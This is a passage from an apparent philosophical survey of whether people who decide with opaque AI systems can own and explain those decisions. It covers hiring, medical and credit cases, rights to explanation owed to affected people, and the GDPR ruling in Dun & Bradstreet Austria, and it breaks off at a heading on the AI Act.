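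Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, apply a version of this condition to a doctor who relies on an opaque medical system. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and the output may well be true. They argue that his belief could still easily be false, relative to his perspective, because the system is opaque, he has not checked the output and the stakes are high. They conclude that he doesn't know that the output is correct. Pritchard, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues similarly that systems that generate text are an unsafe source, so trusting them does not lead to knowledge.

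A system's 99% record does not give the doctor knowledge that a particular output is correct. A person who holds one lottery ticket among a million has even better odds of losing, but before the draw she does not know that she will lose, because everything she can say about her ticket is equally true of the winning one. Similarly, the system's record does not help the doctor distinguish this output from one of its rare mistakes, whereas a faithful explanation might. Babushkina's animal classifier would correctly label a wolf in the snow, but anyone who learned that it relied on the snow would see that the label was correct by luck.

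The argument is persuasive about knowledge, but its consequences for decisions are more limited. Doctors often have to act on probabilities, and a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic with a 95% chance of working has done nothing wrong and hasn't handed her decision to someone else. Like Herbert when he defers to a good record, she lacks a reason that concerns the particular case. An explanation isn't the only remedy, since a second test or a colleague's reading of the same scan would also help if the trouble comes partly from unchecked outputs.

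### A double standard

Defenders of opaque systems also point out that people are poor at explaining themselves. John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether demanding explanations from algorithms is a double standard. Peters (2022) reports their argument in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. Much human judgment rests on intuitions and hunches, and people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations". They invent reasons after the fact, which hides the mistake. On this view, if we accept such reasons from a judge or a recruiter, we should accept similar ones from a machine.

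The best-known evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness by Petter Johansson and colleagues. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had not chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The philosopher Cameron Buckner concludes that people have to infer their own reasons as an outside observer would, much as a post-hoc explanation method infers what produced a neural network's output.

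Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing in a 2022 paper that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Peters instead disputes the premise that people and algorithms are equally opaque. When a person states her reasons, she both reports on her mind and commits herself to acting on those reasons in future. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience, and then hires someone with even less, can expect her colleagues to object. People learn from childhood to avoid such criticism by acting in line with the reasons they give. So even if a stated reason is a false account of the first decision, it helps to determine the next one. Peters calls this the regulative function of giving reasons.

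Later choice-blindness experiments support the claim. When Johansson's team asked people to choose again between the same two faces, those whose photographs had been switched tended to pick the face they had defended. In a study of political opinions, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about how they had rated a policy statement, and many then argued for the opposite of their original view. The change was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons.

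A post-hoc explanation method does not make the system it describes conform to the explanation. Peters imagines a program that predicts whether offenders will be arrested again. The program relies on ethnicity, but the explanation cites age. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in this population, the explanation correctly predicts many of the program's outputs, but it will not make the program start relying on age. A human judge who cited age could hold herself to it in the next case. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes human reasons more transparent, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

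Peters compares a person deciding alone with a system deciding alone, whereas Susan works with a tool. She can gain the benefit Peters describes only if she is prepared to act against the tool's advice. Suppose she tells an applicant that she rejected him because he lacked a necessary licence, and next week the tool ranks someone without the licence first. She must overrule the ranking to stay consistent with the reason she gave. If she accepts the ranking and finds a new reason instead, her stated reasons do not regulate her decisions.

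The experiments are less reassuring about how Susan acquired the reason. Strandberg's participants grew attached to opinions that an experimenter had covertly given them, and giving reasons seems to have strengthened the attachment. Susan might learn her standards from the tool in the same way, by having to justify its rankings every day. She would then be consistent and able to defend herself, but she might still fail Christman's test of how she acquired those standards.

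Equal opacity also doesn't settle whose decision it is. Even if Susan understood her hunches no better than the tool's scores, the hunches would at least be her own, so only the scores would create Zeiser's attributability gap.

### Why a decision is correct

The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu propose to replace explanations of how a system reached a decision with an account of why the decision is correct, which they consider more useful. A decision is correct when it meets the standards that apply to it, and its correct-making features are the facts that make it meet them. For a medical treatment, these might be that it suits the patient's priorities and that the evidence supports the expected result. In the terms used earlier, they argue that a decision-maker needs to understand the normative reasons for a decision but not the motivating ones.

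They imagine two models. The first is opaque and makes a recommendation. The second has learned the relevant subject matter, including some moral philosophy, and writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation. Baum and colleagues also wanted a second model that gives reasons, but they wanted it to report the considerations that led to the recommendation.

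Learned systems usually rely on proxies, features that happen to go along with the ones that make a decision correct. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that helped a health system decide which patients should get additional resources. It used expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. At the same level of spending, Black patients were sicker than white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need.

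Muralidharan and Savulescu take the case to show that transparency achieves little. Even with a complete account of how the algorithm calculated expected spending, nobody could have judged whether it allocated care correctly without first settling the moral question of what should determine who gets care. If care should go to those with the greatest need, the algorithm was wrong about Black patients. If it should go to those who would benefit most, and people who use less care even when insured would also benefit less, spending might be a fair proxy.

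They are right that transparency was not enough. But the researchers could only ask whether spending was a good proxy once they knew the algorithm used it. A second model that wrote a sensible paragraph about each patient's symptoms might have satisfied every doctor who read one without revealing that the algorithm relied on spending.

A second case makes the proposal more attractive. Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but with nausea, loss of appetite and mouth ulcers. His doctor leans towards treatment, but the system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates in its data with several relevant facts about patients. An explanation that included this would probably alarm the doctor and might lead her to dismiss good advice. A justification would instead be that Dave comes from a culture in which shared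 meals matter enormously, and that he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy them. The doctor had overlooked this information in her own notes. Once she sees its importance, she can recommend palliative care for a reason she understands and accepts.

The doctor very much seems to own this decision, because she understands the reason for it, the reason reflects what she thinks a good doctor should care about, and it now leads her to act. How the system reached its advice seems irrelevant to whether this decision is hers. It becomes relevant with her next patient, who has the same ethnicity but no great interest in food. If she knows that the system based its earlier advice partly on ethnicity, she has a reason to be wary of its advice about him.

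A justification written from established knowledge also cannot show her anything new that the first model has found. *Critical Engagement*, a defence of transparency in healthcare, argues that doctors who can examine a model's reasons may treat it much as they would a colleague, testing those reasons and sometimes revising their own views. They could not do this if the reasons they read were unrelated to the model's.

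Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend a related view but are sceptical about letting a machine write the justification, because they think moral reasoning should stay with people. They compare the task to that of an appeal court. An appeal judge does not try to discover what really moved the trial judge, who may have been a prosecutor once and still favour the police. She asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound. (They allow an exception where there is evidence of a bribe.)

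This model works well for reviewing decisions but poorly for ownership, because an appeal judge can uphold a verdict without making it her own. The decision-maker is in the position of the trial judge. If the trial judge had copied the verdict from a machine and written the opinion afterwards, sound reasons in the opinion would not make the verdict her own judgment. So whether a justification helps Susan own a rejection depends on when she gets it and whether she would change her mind if it turned out to be bad.

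### When a justification should outweigh a better record

A critic of justifiability might say that only an algorithm's reliability supports its answer, and that the written argument adds nothing. Muralidharan and Savulescu respond by comparing two algorithms. A is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, while B is right 80% of the time and supplies a narrative defending its answer. They argue that the user should not always side with A when the two disagree, because B's narrative may reveal a fact that defeats A's answer in that case.

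The narrative has to outweigh a large difference in accuracy. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the algorithms err independently. In 1,000 cases, A will be right and B wrong in about 198 (0.99 × 0.20 × 1,000), while B will be right and A wrong in about 8 (0.01 × 0.80 × 1,000). A is therefore right in 96% of the 206 cases where they disagree. When they disagree, the user should think A about 25 times as likely to be right as B before reading the narrative.

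B's narrative should therefore change her decision only if she would be about 25 times more likely to see such a narrative when B is right than when A is. Suppose she finds B's narrative convincing in 90% of the disagreements in which B is right. She must then find it convincing in fewer than 4% of those in which B is wrong. If she instead finds it convincing in 30% of those, a convincing narrative raises the probability that B is right only from 4% to about 11%, and she should still follow A.

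Dropping the assumption of independence doesn't improve B's odds much. Even if B were right whenever A was wrong, the odds in a disagreement would still be 20 to 1 in A's favour.

A narrative can meet this standard if it contains something she can check. Suppose she reads in B's narrative that the patient is allergic to the drug A recommends, and she finds the allergy in his records. That would hardly ever happen if A were right. Fluent general reasoning is much weaker evidence, because a capable language model can produce it for either answer. In most disagreements, then, A's answer is still more likely to be right, even though the user can't explain it. If she followed B instead, she could defend her decision with reasons, but she would be wrong more often.

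### Fluent justifications for bad decisions

The second model writes an argument whether or not the recommendation is correct, and people may believe the argument even when the recommendation is wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept this risk but argue that genuine justifications keep their force even though bogus ones are possible. Developers can also aim for reliability, they say, which would leave fewer wrong answers to justify. They add that people are better at finding mistakes in somebody else's argument than in their own, which is why journals use peer review. They also expect arguments for wrong answers to contain more errors, since each must include a false claim or a faulty inference, and they cite evidence that language models make up more when asked to defend falsehoods.

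Much of this is a prediction about readers that experiments have to test. The comparison with peer review is doubtful, though, because reviewers have time and expertise and are looking for mistakes, while a tired recruiter who wants to finish a list is looking for a reason to move on.

Some bad decisions also contain no error that a reader could find. In another of Muralidharan and Savulescu's cases, a bank's system rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680. The justification is that his score is below 720, a reasonable threshold for a cautious lender. White applicants in similar circumstances face a threshold of 660, which is reasonable for a bolder lender. The banker reads one justification at a time, agrees with each, and never notices that she is applying two standards.

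Muralidharan and Savulescu recommend regular audits to check that the justifications are consistent with one another. They add that reading an explanation of Sam's case alone would not have exposed the bias either, which seems correct. An audit would protect later applicants, but it would come too late for the banker who has already signed. Her reason for endorsing a threshold of 720 for Sam is sound, and she sincerely accepts it. But she does not know the most important fact about what she is doing, which is that she has endorsed a lower threshold for everybody else, and she would be appalled to learn it.

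### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins argues that the demand for explanation should be aimed at decisions rather than at the systems that make them. Some decisions need explaining because they can harm people, whoever or whatever makes them. A parent will want to know why a child hit her brother, but can accept "I don't know" if the child suddenly starts dancing. It would be silly to conclude from the first case that children in general must be explicable.

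It follows that opaque systems are acceptable for many purposes. A bank's program can flag a card payment as suspicious without an explanation, because the customer can confirm the payment. Robbins discusses another program that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins judges that it can do no harm, since a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than without the program. This assumes that operators stay just as attentive, and Robbins acknowledges the worry that they may stop suspecting a cardiac arrest when the program gives no warning.

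For decisions that do need explaining, Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. A loan officer can reject an explanation that mentions an applicant's height because she knows that height is irrelevant. But Robbins adds that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program, whose rules anyone can read, and don't need machine learning.

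Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admissions test, but still need a learned model to find the combination that picks the best students. One can add that people often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. Susan could not write down everything that makes a good colleague, but she would know at once that an applicant's postcode should not matter.

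The reply is less of a defense of opaque systems than it may seem, because people can read a model with two inputs and two weights. If the weights reflect a view about what makes a good student, somebody at the law school still has to decide whether to endorse them. A weaker form of Robbins's dilemma applies here, since the more clearly decision-makers know their own standards, the less they gain from a system whose standards they can't see.

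*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* considers a model that manages hospital admissions. Staff may know what the model was designed to do and still be unable to explain why one patient got a bed and another did not. Robbins could agree, and would conclude that the hospital shouldn't use an opaque model for that decision. The two positions differ less over ownership than over whether to look for better explanations or more suitable uses for the system.

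### Dividing the work of deliberation

In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira questions whether people need to understand the guidance they follow. Much of social life depends on what Ferreira calls a division of deliberative labour. Patients follow medical advice that they would need years of training to evaluate, and one court may accept another's finding without reopening the matter.

A knowing conformer follows guidance and understands what justifies it, while a mere conformer follows it without understanding why. A child may stay away from a hot stove because she knows that it burns or because her parents told her to, and either way she doesn't get burnt. Her parents' instruction is not what makes staying away a good idea, but obeying it reliably achieves the same result. Ferreira calls this an alternative method. A bank manager who follows an algorithm's risk categories is like the child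 who obeys her parents. Lending can still benefit both the bank and the business even if nobody, including the manager, can say why the algorithm put the business in a particular category.

Ferreira distinguishes this view from reliabilism, a similar-sounding theory about when a belief is justified. Even if the manager is justified in believing that a business will repay, she can't tell when the algorithm will go wrong, repair it when it does, or hold anyone to account. Ferreira's claim is about action, namely that people who take part in processes they don't understand can achieve more than they could alone. Insisting on full understanding would limit them to goals they could reach by their own reasoning.

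Ferreira admits that mere conformity is second-best, chiefly because it leaves people unable to apply what they have learned to new cases. A manager who notices that the algorithm takes customer reviews into account may give them far too much weight when she judges a business herself. Algorithms can make the same kind of mistake. Some programs for diagnosing skin cancer learned to associate cancer with rulers in photographs, because doctors more often place a ruler beside lesions that turn out to be cancerous.

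If the process works and serves a worthwhile end, as the argument assumes, then relying on an opaque system need not diminish a person's agency. But a person can have agency in this sense while owning very little. The manager, like Susan when she endorses her tool as a policy, can own the decision to use the algorithm without owning the refusal of a particular business. Ferreira also accepts that mere conformity is not enough where the purpose of a process includes the participants' own understanding, as in education and perhaps in legal judgment. The same exception applies to a recruiter's or a doctor's work if part of her job is to give reasons for her decisions.

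### Explaining the decision without the system

Buijsman tries to satisfy both sides. Against London and the other defenders of reliability, Buijsman argues that a system's accuracy can differ from that of the decisions people make with it, since they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. People also find it harder to challenge or correct a mistaken decision when nobody can say what reasoning produced it. But Buijsman doubts that current methods can give adequate explanations of opaque systems, so strictly requiring them would ban these systems from important decisions. Buijsman therefore proposes requiring an explanation of only the final decision, and giving the system a role that lets the human explain that decision without mentioning the system's output.

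Buijsman gives three examples. Shao Zhang and colleagues built a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis entirely by the results of tests she understands. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, instead of the usual two radiologists, and women went for further tests if either flagged something suspicious. A health insurer let a system automatically approve claims with high scores. Employees assessed all other claims without its help, so that a person could account for every rejection.

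The sepsis design preserves ownership best. The system influences which possibilities the doctor considers, as a colleague might, but she decides on evidence she can assess. The design also keeps much of the system's advantage, because checking an answer is often easier than thinking of it. Buijsman notes that this depends on doctors remaining good at judging which tests are needed.

The screening example is less clear. If the system flags a mammogram in which the radiologist saw nothing, the only explanation for calling the woman back is that the system flagged it. The doctor who later diagnoses her can explain the diagnosis, but the decision to recall her still depends on an opaque output, and Buijsman agrees that this decision is high-stakes. The recall may still be a good decision, since further tests will show whether the system was right.

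At the insurer, the employees own their rejections because they get no help with them. If the system would judge the difficult claims better than they do, the insurer gives up that advantage where it would be most valuable. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final results, despite the difficulties of working with it, its outcomes are no reason to avoid it. The case for the restricted role would then rest on other values, such as people's control over their own lives.

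So the proposal has few drawbacks where an independent check exists, but serious ones where the system's judgment is better than anything people can verify. Hiring has few independent checks. A tool could point Susan to twenty promising applicants she might have missed, and after reading their applications she could explain each invitation in her own terms. She could not explain the 230 rejections without mentioning the tool, because she would not have read those applications. The insurer's arrangement avoids this problem by automating favourable decisions and leaving rejections to people, but with 250 applicants for one post, that would mean reading nearly every application.

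## What is owed to the person the decision affects

The 230 people whose applications Susan rejects unread have claims of their own, and an explanation that satisfied her might not help them. Philosophers have defended several such claims. A leaflet or a helpline could meet some of them, with little effort from Susan. Others require her, or somebody at her company, to have reasons and be ready to defend them.

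### Speaking up for oneself

In the late 2000s, Washington, D.C. began scoring its schoolteachers with a system called IMPACT and fired those with the lowest scores. The scoring model was complex and confidential, and the fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had seen colleagues dismissed, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

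In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) uses the case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations. The right protects an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. People use this ability when they help to shape a rule, plan their lives to meet it, or get a mistaken or unfair decision corrected. The argument covers hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that control important goods such as credit and jobs.

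People need different explanations for different kinds of self-advocacy. Someone planning ahead needs a general causal explanation, which covers what the rule is and what tends to produce the result it rewards. A would-be borrower needs to know what makes people likely to repay loans, not how the software processed one file. Someone contesting a decision needs a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in her case. A causal account of the system would not be enough, because it would not tell her whether the factors that affected her score should have counted.

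Evidence of unfairness alone is usually not enough for someone to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, took a personality test for each, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red". Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with so little evidence would have done nothing. An applicant who hears that her credit score cost her a job is unlikely to know that the employer treated it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

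The right to an explanation seldom extends to the motives behind a particular decision. In Australia, an automated system estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly across the year, then sent them debt notices based on those estimates. The estimates were often wrong for people with seasonal or irregular work. Once the general method was public, people could challenge their notices without knowing more about how the system had handled their own case.

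Explanations cost money, and they may be too crude to use if simple or too complicated to follow if accurate. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules at a high level and providing free experts, as welfare offices once provided caseworkers who could say which document was missing. Institutions should not use a high-stakes system that distributes harms or entitlements if people have no chance to learn how to comply. Vredenburgh treats one employer's decision about one application as less serious. US discrimination law, for instance, makes employers justify a hiring practice only once there is statistical evidence against it. Susan's company may therefore owe each rejected applicant rather little until such evidence appears, and a colleague of hers could supply it.

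### Knowing what to change

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a program, GOV-1, that selects people for all government jobs. It is fair, it picks better candidates than any rival, the public trusts it, and rejected applicants can have another system reconsider them. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes for a government career can't tell whether to take an extra maths course, keep her role in the student union or go abroad for a year. Vaassen concludes that opacity threatens her autonomy even when nothing else is wrong with the system, because it hides how she could affect a decision that will shape her life.

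A causal account fully satisfies this demand. Vaassen defines opacity as not being in a position to grasp the causal explanations of a system's outcomes. The student needs to know which changes in her answers would reliably change the result, and researchers can find this out by varying the system's inputs without examining its internal workings. But the account has to suit her. Telling her that one node in a network activated another would be true but useless, and the "smallest" change to her application may be moving house, when finding a better-paid job would be easier for her.

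Susan could meet this demand without having a view on what makes a good employee. If her tool came with an accurate sheet headed "what would have raised your score", she could attach it to every rejection.

Vaassen and Vredenburgh both ask for causal information. Vaassen's student learns what raises her score, whereas Vredenburgh wants people to learn what produces the result the score is supposed to measure, partly to discourage gaming. Vaassen concedes that gaming is a danger. If students learned that GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, they would join for the credit, and membership would soon be a weaker sign of whether they could argue. Publishing the criteria might also mostly help those who can afford to meet them.

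Another objection is political. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk considers a child-protection system that lists what parents must do to get a child back. It might require them to keep appointments, move house or undergo psychiatric treatment. They would have little choice but to obey, and they couldn't question whether the change had anything to do with their child's safety. The information helps them get the child back, but it also gives the state more power over how they live. Pamuk would rather the whole system be justified by standards that citizens have settled politically. That seems right where the instructions are intrusive. The objection matters less for a student choosing between courses, who can ignore the advice and bear the consequences.

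### Legitimate power

The person harmed by a decision may not be the only one entitled to an explanation. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from the premise that using power for good ends is not normally enough. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it. Members of the political community must be able to find out whether both conditions hold.

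Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables, chosen at random by a computer, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. She was chosen, but she can't show it, and Lazar doubts that she has given you any reason to obey. On this view, publicity is part of what authority is.

Officials owe explanations mainly to the community that authorises them, but also to the people they decide about. They must be able to explain any decision when asked, though they needn't explain every one. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result. Lazar adds a causal explanation to these normative ones, an audit trail that shows which people contributed to the outcome and who authorised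 them. The trail has to lead to people, so an account of the model's inner workings would not provide it.

For Lazar, a separate argument that the decision was correct would not be enough either, because it leaves open how officials reached the decision and whether it was theirs to make. Lazar compares two people who make the same choices and do equally well, one by following a horoscope and the other by understanding why the choices are good. Lazar argues that the first person is less self-determining, and that the same is true of a community whose officials act in its name for reasons it cannot know. Zeiser makes a similar point about a tool that matches Susan's values by luck, but in Lazar's argument the community lacks the insight.

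These requirements are demanding for a benefits officer but weaker for Susan. Lazar distinguishes power that officials exercise in the community's name from power that a company exercises only with the community's permission, and allows that procedural standards may not apply to the second kind. An ordinary employer choosing its staff seems to exercise power of this second kind.

### Terms that people could reasonably endorse

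In *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) raise a different objection to IMPACT. Under their Reasonable Endorsement Test, an action is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that each person subject to the action could reasonably endorse. People can reasonably endorse a principle if it fits their own values or is a fair term of social cooperation. Teachers could accept a system that removed bad teachers, but Rubel and colleagues give four grounds for thinking that teachers could not accept IMPACT.

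- **Reliability.** A large part of the score came from a "value-added" model, which tries to isolate a teacher's contribution to pupils' test results. The American Statistical Association reports that studies attribute only about 1% to 14% of the variation in such results to teachers.
- **Responsibility.** Many pupils were poor, and some were hungry, ill or homeless. Their teachers could not be responsible for that.
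- **Stakes.** The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. Had it sent the same scores privately to teachers as feedback, they might have accepted them, flaws and all.
- **Relative burden.** The system probably did more harm to minority teachers, who more often worked in the poorest districts.

If the city had published every line of the model, the teachers would have understood the system better but still had good reason to reject it, because none of these complaints is about missing information.

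Rubel and colleagues regard the four conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* they add that the person affected has a claim to information. Their main example began in 2015, when an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself. She wanted him to move into her flat. The manager of the complex ran a screening program, which reported that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, offence or outcome. No court had convicted him. The manager adopted the program's conclusion and refused him, and Arroyo could not contest the record because even the manager did not know what was in it.

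Arroyo could have used information to correct or mitigate the result, which Rubel and colleagues call practical agency. Information also matters for cognitive agency, a person's control over how she understands her own situation, so Arroyo has a claim to it even when she can't change the outcome. She may need technical detail to act, but to understand her situation it may be enough to know that an automated check took place, what its limits are and which factors mattered. A causal account would provide much of this if it included the morally important facts, such as that the check did not account for Mikhail's condition.

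### Endorsement by users and by affected persons

"Endorse" now has two uses that are easy to confuse. Susan's endorsement of a tool's values depends on what she actually thinks of them, but an applicant could *reasonably endorse* a system she has never thought about, because that depends on how the system treats people.

Suppose Susan is hiring a bookkeeper, and an opaque program marks a test in which applicants look for errors in a set of accounts. The program's marks are equally accurate for every group, and they agree closely with those of experienced bookkeepers who don't know whose work they are reading. Applicants know beforehand that speed and accuracy both count. They can practise, and anyone who fails can try again a month later. An applicant could reasonably endorse this process. But Susan doesn't know how the program trades speed against accuracy, so she can't say whether she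 would put a quick, slightly careless bookkeeper above a slow and exact one. The ranking depends on a value judgment that she has not accepted, and the decision to follow the ranking is hers only in the way that adopting a policy is.

Someone can fully own a decision and still fail to justify it to the person it affects. Rubel and colleagues discuss a lawsuit in Tennessee, where the state's value-added system did not test the subject that Teresa Wagner taught. Her evaluation therefore combined her own excellent classroom observations with a score for the whole school. The school's score lowered her result, and she lost a bonus. Suppose a head teacher understands this formula perfectly and believes in it. She thinks that a school succeeds or fails together, would have written the same rule, and defends it to anyone who asks. Her decision to withhold the bonus is fully her own, but Wagner still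 has good reason to reject it, because it penalises her for lessons she didn't teach. A better explanation of the formula might help Wagner draft a complaint, but it would not otherwise help her.

### Reasons that a system does not have

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that opaque systems can provide what these arguments require. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her short loan history made a difference to its refusal. That may be all she needs to know what to change, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she must also learn why loan history counts. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might count only because it correlates with wealth.

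Taylor takes this to be a request for a reason explanation, one that gives an agent's own motivation. Software has no motivation to report, and Taylor compares asking for it to asking a cloud why it rained. The software may be carrying out the lender's reasons by proxy, but companies often keep those reasons secret. In the most complex systems, it may be impossible to identify which factors made a difference. And if institutions did provide everything that people have reason to want, the public would scrutinise banks, hospitals and police forces far more closely than it ever scrutinised actuaries or bank managers. Taylor doesn't think this last point is decisive, but it makes the right more demanding to fulfil.

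The objection is strongest against anyone who asks for the system's own motives, which Vredenburgh does not. A lender can explain why loan history should count even if no person chose it and the software merely selected it as useful. If the lender can't justify using it, the applicant can reasonably object to that. Secrecy is also a weak reason to call an explanation impossible, since the company could end it. The more serious problem is that a lender might give a respectable reason for using a feature that in practice is a proxy for wealth.

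Taylor proposes judging systems by their outcomes instead of asking for reasons. A lender that consistently favours the rich would then have to justify that pattern, whatever it says about loan history. But a particular applicant can't learn what to do next from figures on who gets refused, and Taylor leaves open how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

### Consideration

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, focus on duties other than explanation. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties. Some of the duties are practical and others concern evidence. The paper's discussion of evidence covers accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using evidence that it would be morally wrong to use. Violations count heavily against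 opaque systems, though not always conclusively.

This idea accounts for a wrong in the Arroyo case that a right to information does not address. The manager never considered whether a man who could not walk or speak was capable of the crimes in question. If the screening company had sent Arroyo the full record the next morning, she would have known what to dispute, but the decision would still have been made without anyone considering her son's situation. The same is true for the applicants whom a recruiter rejects after glancing at a red score.

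Of all the claims made for affected persons, the claim to consideration is closest to what Susan needs to own her decision, because she can hardly weigh the evidence about an applicant without some view of her own about what matters. One can still be present without the other, since the imaginary head teacher might consider Wagner's record for an afternoon and then apply the same unfair rule. Consideration also can't plausibly require Susan to give each of 250 applicants an equal share of her time, and it is hard to say how much less would be enough.

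### Passing on the system's reasons

When Apple launched a credit card in 2019, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's husband got a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, think the company owed her a specific account of how the system had reached that result. They argue that people who hand over their data cannot foresee what companies will do with it, so their consent is incomplete without the assurance of an explanation afterwards.

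If the representative had been able to read out the features that lowered the customer's limit, that would have satisfied Vaassen, as long as the list was accurate and the customer could act on it. Vredenburgh and Lazar would also require someone to say why those features should count, and Lazar would want to know who had decided that they did. The representative needn't be the one who decided. A tax clerk can explain a rule she dislikes, give the government's reasons for it and tell the taxpayer how to appeal. She fulfils the institution's duty without owning the rule. This works as long as the reasons exist somewhere and someone with the power to change the decision is prepared to defend them, but the manager in the Arroyo case had no reasons to pass on.

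Unlike the clerk, Susan formally makes the decision herself. If she rejected an applicant only because his score was red, the honest answer to his question is that she followed the score. She can add that a two-year gap between jobs lowered it, which he may find useful. But if she presents the gap as her own reason, he will object to a judgment she never made. Once he tells her what he was doing in those two years, she has to judge for herself whether it matters, since the printout can't settle that, and reverse the rejection if it does.

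## What the law requires of explanations and of the human who decides

When a lender refuses a loan because of a credit score, the law may require it to tell the borrower why and to have a person, not just software, make the decision. These duties come from different rules, and a lender can meet one without the other. It can send an accurate list of reasons for a refusal that no employee considered, or have an employee weigh every file carefully and tell the borrower nothing. Some of the rules encourage people like Susan to own their decisions, although legislators wrote neither duty for that purpose. Others require very little.

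### Meaningful information under the GDPR

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone who faces an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision, because the regulation mentions such an explanation only in its non-binding preamble.

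The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained the score properly. It had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so, although the agency had told CK nothing further. When CK went back to court, the judges noticed that the score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, so it could hardly have been the assessment that led the operator to refuse her.

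The CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and what result it produced. The agency had to describe, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Sending her a formula or an account of every computational step would not satisfy this duty, because neither would be intelligible enough, and the agency could not use its system's complexity as an excuse. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the result it had reported to her differed from the one that counted against her.

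The words "actually applied" exclude the substitute that Muralidharan and Savulescu propose, a separate argument that the decision is correct. An agency that gave CK a persuasive argument that people in her position are poor risks would not comply unless it also described how it had actually assessed her. But the counterfactual that the Court was willing to accept gives her only causal information. If CK learns that she would have got the contract with a different address, she knows what to complain about, but she has been given no justification for judging people by their addresses.

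The right to an explanation exists so that people can use their right under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU reasoned that nobody can do this properly without understanding what led to the decision. The Vienna court had wanted to go further and let CK check the explanation for herself. Its expert proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt this proposal, so CK would depend largely on a regulator or a court to find out whether a clear and plausible explanation was true.

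Under the CJEU's ruling on trade secrets, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, or another person's data, can no longer decide for itself to withhold it. It must give the material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

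All these rights belong to the affected person. Karlan's hiring manager Hallie, whose vendor told her that its filter was a business secret, could not use Article 15 to learn how the filter had treated other people. But her employer would have to answer the applicants, and would need some information from the vendor to do so. A duty owed to applicants can therefore indirectly get information to the employer, though it may reach only the legal department and not Hallie.

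### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

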